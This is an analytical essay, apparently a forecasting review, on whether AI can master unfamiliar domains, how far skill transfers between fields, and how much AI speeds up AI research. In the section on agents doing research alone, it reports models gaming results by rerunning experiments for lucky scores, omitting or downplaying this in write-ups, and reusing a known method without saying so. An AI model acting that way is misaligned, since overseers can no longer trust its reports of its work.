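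The games are also very short. Most people who finished one took less than ten minutes, so the baseline measures how well people play in their first few minutes. Mastering a domain takes longer. The keen players of the week-old board game might have played for forty hours before the system arrived. ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether an AI that learns faster than people for ten minutes would still do so over the next forty hours. The AI might learn more slowly than people by then, for example because its notes had become too long to use well.

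The 135 games seem to count as separate domains, because they differ in their rules and goals and Astra had to discover both. A strict critic could still call them a single domain, small puzzle games with hidden rules, and say that Astra has mastered that one and has yet to enter another. Even if the games are separate domains, each is tiny, so the fair conclusion is that Astra can enter very small, closed domains and outperform most people there after very little experience. In March no leading model could do that even occasionally, and many people expected it to require a new kind of learning.

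### New commercial video games

A commercial video game would be a bigger step, since players may need dozens of hours to finish it and must handle text, money, enemies and long-term plans. AI has finished several older ones. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. These successes are weak evidence about T2, because many guides to both games are available online.

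The closest thing to a test on an unseen game is Sol's win in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended. The business professor Ethan Mollick showed Sol winning a daily challenge, which the game generates at random, so Sol couldn't have memorised it. But the game is a sequel, and knowing the first one gives a player a large advantage. Mollick also showed only one win, without a count of failed attempts or a comparison with people who were new to the game. There seems to be no larger study of AI on new commercial games, though one would be easy to run.

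Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Steam adds thousands of games every year, so AI would have to learn a great variety of simulated worlds, including ones it was not trained on.

The forecast doesn't define what it means to beat a game. Plenty of ordinary players finish adventure games, and competitive games have no end to reach. T2 would require AI to play a game better than people with similar experience of it. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently doesn't expect AI to master all work soon after it masters games. Physical work may explain part of that delay, but the delay also fits the view that a game is much easier to learn than a job.

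### Learning over days and weeks

ARC Prize uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next. This is a modest form of continual learning, because Astra's notes last for only one game.

Some harnesses keep more information. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that saves memories, writes reusable skills and improves its own instructions while it works. It began Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald with no saved memories or special tools, and reached early and mid-game milestones in both. Faisal reports that the winners of the ARC Prize's paper competition took a simpler approach, giving a model a record of everything it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code.

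Both methods store experience outside the model. They may be enough for a game, where the useful lessons are mostly facts and rules that a model can write down, but it is less clear that they would work for tacit skills, such as knowing when a claimant is exaggerating. A file with ten thousand notes on past claims might also be less useful than a claims handler's trained judgement, because the model would have to find the right notes for each new claim.

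No published test appears to track a leading model's progress over days or weeks in an unfamiliar domain and compare it with people's. ARC Prize hopes to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. It is about inventing new ideas, so it may not fill this gap.

### A test that would show dynamic-domain ability

In a convincing test, the developer would hand over a finished model and its harness before an independent group chose six new domains, so that nobody at the company could prepare for them. Two could be commissioned multiplayer games, and two could be invented software tools with unusual rules. The last two should be real work with slow and imperfect feedback, such as handling claims under a new kind of insurance policy, with a human checking each decision before it took effect.

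In each domain, thirty capable people would learn full-time for eight weeks. The AI would get the same documents, teachers and number of games or cases. It would have unlimited time to think and could practise in any simulator it built itself. One copy of the system would have to learn all six domains, and the testers would retest it on the first at the end to see whether it had forgotten anything. They would also change an important rule halfway through, because a system that had only found a lucky strategy would then fall behind.

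The testers would measure skill several times, perhaps after 10, 30 and 100 games or cases, because the ranking might change with practice. If the AI led after 10 and trailed after 100, ARC-AGI-3 would have measured only the easy beginning of learning. If the AI beat nearly everyone at the games and software but not at the claims, it would be a dynamic-domain AI only for domains it can simulate. If it also beat them at the claims, T2 would have arrived.

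## Evidence on whether skill carries over between domains

Nobody has run such a test, so the dispute over the interval rests on less direct evidence about transfer. Lifland expects an AI that is superb at AI research to become good at most other fields soon afterwards, while Reed expects each field to need its own practice. They disagree partly about how much training in one field improves a model's work in another, which researchers can measure.

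### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on a range of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.) The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics.

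People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI, using the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. His preliminary results show strong positive correlations between scores on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates how much a single factor explains. The method, principal component analysis, gives each benchmark a weight and adds up a model's weighted scores:

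C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ is the model's score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. The analysis chooses the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models, then looks for further components unrelated to the first. Here the first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that rates highly on it tends to be good at everything. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores by estimating them from similar cases, which may have made the common factor look stronger than it is.

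The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that models mostly gain the skills their developers work on. Researchers disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, in which Burnell's group found three factors and Ilic found one.

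Even a very strong common factor wouldn't prove transfer. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything a model does, so raising it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

A small example shows how the contingent world can produce perfect correlations. Suppose that a model's score in a field depends only on its practice in that field:

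score = 20 × log₁₀(practice tasks / 100).

| Model | Maths tasks | Law tasks | Maths score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Large | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Maths specialist | 100,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 20 |

Among the first three models, the maths and law scores are perfectly correlated and one component explains all the variation. Practice in one field does nothing for the other, but the larger models had more practice in both. Adding the specialist cuts the correlation to 0.45. If maths practice did help with law, the specialist would score more than 20 in law, so a specialist is far more informative than another all-rounder. Leading developers have little reason to release specialists, and Epoch AI's data consist mostly of all-rounders. The range of release dates also inflates the correlations in those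 data, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything.

### The pace of progress in different fields

If one ability governed everything, AI should improve in many fields at about the same time. METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model takes. METR fits a curve in which the model's chance of completing a task of length t is

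P = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h))),

where h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β is roughly 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 35% of two-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method to nine benchmarks.

| Field | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
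|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind, because a 50-fold gap takes 4 × log₂(50), or about 23 months, to close at one doubling every four months. No field showed clear signs of slowing down.

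The similar doubling times could reflect a shared ability, or developers working on every field at once. The difference in levels is stronger evidence. A model that could finish an hour-long programming task often failed a one-minute task that required clicking, so most of its skill had not carried over. But the cause may have been narrow. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks reportedly caused 75% of the failures examined, and such errors could make even a model with excellent judgement fail. Tesla's slow progress is hardly evidence either way, because its cars run a different system from the language models.

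In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate for visual computer use and added that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR doesn't appear to have rerun the whole comparison since, so these figures don't show how far behind computer use is now.

Time horizons within single fields are still growing rapidly. METR (2026) refitted its software trend and again got a long-run doubling time of 196 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for the period after 2023 as about 129 days. In offensive computer security, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the doubling time has been 5.7 months since 2024, and two models from early 2026 reached horizons of just over three hours. The software measure now has too few hard tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried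 a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

These fields are also a biased sample. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy for developers to train on. Management and nursing, the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in any benchmark METR examined.

### Training in one field and testing in others

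Researchers can test whether skill carries over by training a model in one domain and measuring it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. The model also improved at coding, science questions and planning. A second copy, trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, lost much of what it had learned before. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

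In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues later trained the same base model on the maths problems from that study. They also trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Each run involved about 1.6 million attempts at problems. The table gives percentage scores from both studies before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen (2025) | Qwen (2026) | Gemma (2026) |
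|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

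Qwen's gains in coding, science and planning appeared in both studies, which is good evidence of some transfer. But the gains in science and coding were much smaller in the second study, and two small gains outside reasoning became losses. The large rise in planning in 2025 is probably mostly an artefact. Before training, the same model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so the test conditions must have differed, and training may largely have taught the model to answer in the expected format. Gemma improved by only two points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to carry over to other domains.

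Transfer from coding to mathematics looked stronger. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 33.1% without them. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one year's result is limited evidence, but Qwen also made a smaller gain on the 2025 competition.

They explain the mixture of gains and losses by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded strategies more common, including on other tasks that the model treats in a similar way. In the simplest version of their theory, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new task is

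p(S ∩ M) / p(S),

where S is the set of strategies that training favours, M is the set that works on the new task, and p is how often the model used them before. Suppose it used strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and that mathematics rewards A and B. A new task that needs B becomes easier, because the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A task that needs C becomes impossible, because the model never tries C again.

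The recorded solutions fit this account fairly well. Over 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, though a rare strategy could easily fail to appear in 16 answers. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favor strategies it already has, it can help in a new domain where one of those strategies works, but it won't give the model a new one.

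*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time, then tested them on all six. The models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science after training in other domains. They improved much at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Training in other domains also raised scores far more on the easier mathematics and coding tests than on the harder ones.

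A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each as a specialist, and sometimes better. A model trained on a larger version of the mixed data scored 39% on a type of logic-grid puzzle, while three rival models of the same size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. These results, like Gato's, show that one network can hold many skills without much interference between them. That helps a developer who wants to cover more domains, but the rivals' low scores suggest that models may do poorly in domains left out of their training.

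The least encouraging results come from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains used in that training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. The researchers then trained a small model on 40,000 problems from mathematics, coding or knowledge-heavy fields. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy problems did improve mathematics and coding, so transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

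Most of these models had 32 billion weights or fewer and answered short questions. Lifland's argument is about long projects, where planning and recovering from mistakes matter more. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing it. After training on long tasks that used many tools but included no software engineering, the model scored 3.5 to 9.6 points higher on three outside tests of tool use. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), from the same research group, reports that training on long office tasks also raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

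That supports the idea that working methods carry over from one occupation to another. But the tool-use experiment was a single training run without full error estimates, and even after a six-point gain the model failed most of the software tasks. Software was also hardly new to the model, since language models see a great deal of code in pretraining.

### Understanding science and predicting it

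Skill can fail to carry over even between two tasks in the same field. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether an advance would happen by a given date, which mechanism would make it possible, how to achieve it, and when it would appear.

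GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time when asked about advances made after its training data ended. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". Its predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late. One question was about a kind of opioid that would strengthen pain relief from other opioids in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted the discovery for November 2029, but the result had come out in December 2025.

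The yes-or-no questions may make the weakness look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues created the false claims by altering real findings, so a model often had to judge whether a very specific and obscure statement was the true version. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it had presumably read about. Something other than poor foresight must therefore have lowered its score. The best bots have roughly tied with professional forecasters on Metaculus, so AI is not bad at forecasting in general.

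Still, the gap between 79% and chance is large. A model can be good at explaining how a discovery might work but not at judging whether anyone will make it. Research taste depends partly on such judgements, so there is reason to doubt that a model that learns to solve set problems will also learn to choose research directions without separate training.

### Why ability is uneven

One explanation for uneven ability, roughly Reed's, is that models are good at whatever their training data contained. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which mathematics, coding and science improved so easily because pretraining had already covered them, and training in another domain only brought the knowledge out. Law and medicine are hard to explain this way, because plenty has been written about both, yet Hu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics and coding did little to improve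 performance in them. Perhaps tests in law and medicine depend more on knowing facts and weighing ambiguous evidence than on careful reasoning.

The other main explanation is that models are good at tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can give them almost unlimited practice at those tasks. This explains why AI can be far ahead in mathematics and still struggle to work as a video editor.

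The two explanations are hard to separate because most fields that computers can check are also those where developers have supplied the most practice. Logic-grid puzzles help separate them, since they are easy to check but probably rare in ordinary text. Models without practice at these puzzles did very poorly, which fits the data explanation. Direct practice then improved their results greatly, as the checking explanation predicts.

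*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) weakens the strictest version of the checking explanation. Small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on maths problems with exact checking. Performance on open-ended tasks improved most when the training requests were also open-ended and a model scored the answers, whereas exact checking soon stopped helping. So developers can train AI in fields without exact answers, provided the scoring is good enough. For the insurer's new claims, the scoring model would have to distinguish good settlements from bad ones before the courts had decided any such claims.

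The explanations make different predictions about domains that a system has never trained on.

| Explanation | Week-old board game | New kind of insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good only if it resembles familiar games | Good only if it resembles familiar claims |
| Automatic checking | Weak at first, then improves fast through scored practice | Weak at first, and improves slowly |
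| One general ability | Learns quickly | Learns quickly |

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the last row for very small games, but they fit the first row equally well if the model had already been trained on similar games. Epoch AI has proposed testing whether the general factor also predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained on, but it concedes that outsiders can't tell which tasks would be unusual for a model.

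A group that controls the training could settle the matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) already uses a suitable basic design, which is to train an agent in one environment and test it in all the others. A larger version would train copies of one model on 10, 50 and 200 domains, with the same total number of tasks, and then give each copy the same experience of a domain invented afterwards. In the earlier notation, the transfer to a new domain d after an amount of experience e is

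T(d, e) = S₂₀₀(d, e) − S₁₀(d, e),

where S₂₀₀ and S₁₀ are the skills of the copies that trained on 200 and 10 domains. If the extra domains bring only broad coverage, T should be large when d resembles one of them and close to zero when it doesn't. Real transfer would make T clearly positive even in domains unlike any of the 200.

Most of the published experiments measure only T(d, 0), the benefit before the model has any practice in the new domain. T2 depends more on how the model improves with practice. Suppose both copies settle 40% of the insurer's new claims correctly at the start. If the copy that trained on 200 domains reaches 80% after thirty claims and the other reaches only 50%, training on many domains has helped the first copy learn faster, an effect that T(d, 0) doesn't measure.

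## Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research

The short-interval view is that AI will make AI research much faster, and that faster research will soon produce a system able to master a trade it has never encountered. Several organisations tried to measure the speed of research in 2026, but almost nobody has directly studied whether the gains reach new trades.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

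The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied Anthropic's internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

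Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried Anthropic's unreleased models itself. It did see their scores and learn when most employees first got to use them. Those dates matter because a model can be helping with research before the public knows it exists.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

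| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The range in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Based on the visible evidence alone, the pace of progress might have increased by a tenth or nearly tripled.

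METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. The released models alone could be read that way, but adding the unreleased ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

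The arrival of reasoning models complicates the comparison. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, but the speed-up seemed to come from these models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period began before Anthropic had released a reasoning model, so some of the later acceleration may be the normal pace for reasoning models. But the one-off jump fell inside the earlier period and would have made progress in that period look faster. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

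### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff don't agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, employees' average answer was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

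METR had good reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence, since programmers' own estimates of their gains from AI had proved unreliable. In its early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be much larger, because some of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most had dropped out.

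Yet if AI really has roughly doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) A model's ability depends on both training computation and software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the total from two units to four.

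Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

research speed = labour^½ × experiment computation^½.

If experiments are held fixed, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She finds this surprisingly close to the figure of twelve from the staff polls.

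It is much further from an estimate that METR (2026) made in July. If researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and their code output rose eightfold, the same kind of formula makes them 8^½, or about 2.8, times as productive. Even that could be too high, since AI tends to write longer programs than people do for the same job, and some of the extra code is barely useful. Either researchers' productivity rose more than threefold between July and October, or at least one of the two calculations is far from accurate.

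In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli raises an objection that would explain part of the gap. He argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had every reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. To triple progress through labour alone, a company would need about 7.4 times as much labour. If it also triples its research computation, it needs only three times as much. After accounting for the added computation, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

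METR's finding about *training* computation doesn't refute his argument, because experiments use computing power too. If he is right, the past year is also weaker evidence for software-only acceleration, which has to happen while computing power stays roughly fixed.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The kinds of material METR says it couldn't publish include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

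The missing material on bottlenecks is the most serious gap for anyone trying to forecast T2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take that conclusion on trust, even though it supports a short interval more strongly than the doubling itself does.

Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's incentives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and regulators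 might welcome that news less.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, but in the private version of its account it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher factor plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

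METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Neither this nor the redactions gives a strong reason to think the estimate is biased upward. However, many well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up, including Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Experts can't check the estimate, though they would especially want to because it surprised them.

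### What the companies report about themselves

By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

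By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been talking about models finished after the October study, or using the term loosely. An interview remark is weaker evidence than an internal index, so the October finding deserves more weight until the company publishes new figures.

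The two companies could both be right. Anthropic focused on coding agents earlier, and it may have had more to gain from them because it had a slow stretch before late 2025. If only some companies have sped up, that would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models. The two companies also use different indexes, and nobody has scored both companies' unreleased models on the same one.

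Anthropic reports that Claude leads more than 26% of its AI research work. The company has also shared a graph of how many of its research tasks fall at each level of automation. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the graph that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027. Such figures depend heavily on how the company counts research work. If Claude leads a quarter of all tasks but those are mostly routine runs and bug fixes, people could still be making nearly all the choices that determine how good the next model is.

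The Decoder reported earlier in the year that, according to Anthropic, people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic limited this claim to incremental work between major changes of approach. The percentage also gives equal weight to "try a slightly lower learning rate" and "abandon this method". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

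### Two attempts to let agents do the research alone

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO. Epoch AI asked each to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

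Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when both methods ran for the same amount of time, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Without matching the time, Sol's figure is 35%, but that is generous because its method made training much slower. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying older techniques.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. A company that handed its research to agents like these would have to pay people to check everything, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

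The original test was no longer suitable for newer models, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Even with the idea, neither model matched the paper's results, so making it work was also an obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A second model and harness failed in much the same way.

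These results count strongly against the idea that mid-2026 models could run a research programme alone. They count only weakly against METR's estimate, because an assistant that can't choose a good question may still save a researcher days of programming. The samples are also tiny, since one test used one paper and the other used two. Both tests favour people, too. Epoch AI chose a human method that had already worked, but most methods people try fail, and another human team with the same starting point and computing power might well have failed too. In the other test, the graders had spent months on their own answers and may have been hard to impress with a different one.

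OpenAI likewise judged in July that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). But models have improved quickly since then, and Owen and Bye say that even the models they tested did far better than those from a year earlier.

### Why faster researchers may not mean faster research

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

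speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 spent thinking and coding and 40 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, they take six days and the project takes 46, so research runs about 2.2 times as fast. If the thinking and coding took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

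The law is probably too strict for AI research, because it assumes that the experiments stay the same. Researchers with plenty of cheap labour can change them by looking for bugs before an expensive run, stopping bad runs early, and getting more out of small tests. Cotra's formula allows labour to substitute for experiments in this way, and puts no upper limit on the speedup. The table compares the two when labour and experiments each account for half.

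| Labour becomes faster by | Research speed-up, Amdahl's law | Research speed-up, Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |

When AI makes labour twice as fast, the two models' predictions are hard to tell apart. At a hundred times they differ completely, but no company has reached that speed-up yet. If AI has tripled the rate of software progress at Anthropic, as Cotra's reading of METR suggests, then the strict version with equal shares is already wrong, because it allows at most a doubling. But extra computing power for experiments could also explain the tripling, which is why Tadepalli's objection matters so much.

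### When the loop grows and when it fades

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, software-only acceleration depends on whether the AI researchers improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. The need for experiments makes that condition tougher. Let S again be software efficiency and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Let a be labour's share in a formula like Greenblatt's, and suppose that the amount of effective AI labour grows in proportion to S^k. With computing power fixed, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to

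S^(ak − β).

The loop grows if ak is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

This example uses Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for a, an illustrative 0.8 for β, and a first doubling that takes four months. The value of k is 1 if doubling efficiency only lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, and 2 if it also makes each of them as productive as two of the old ones.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
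| ak − β | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 19% longer | 19% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings | 8.2 years | 19 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. So whether there is a burst of progress or a long slowdown depends on a fairly modest difference in how good the AI researchers become, which nobody can currently measure well. The numbers are also unlikely to stay constant. If labour becomes so plentiful that only experiments hold research back, a falls towards zero and the loop fades even when k is 2. A new way to learn more from small experiments would have the opposite effect.

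### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed this question with Patel on 27 November. Erdil thought they disagreed mainly about how likely software-only acceleration was. He meant a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

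Erdil's reason was that the evidence isn't strong enough to justify a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but could slip to 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he is somewhat uncertain.

METR's assessment supports Kokotajlo mostly on when full automation will arrive. If AI has already sped up human researchers this much, an automated researcher looks closer, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier for that reason. The assessment supports him less on what happens next. During the year METR studied, people were still directing the work and Anthropic's computing power was growing, so its findings don't show how an automated loop behaves when computing power is fixed. Erdil's caution on that point is reasonable, although 10% seems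 low given how little anyone knows about k.

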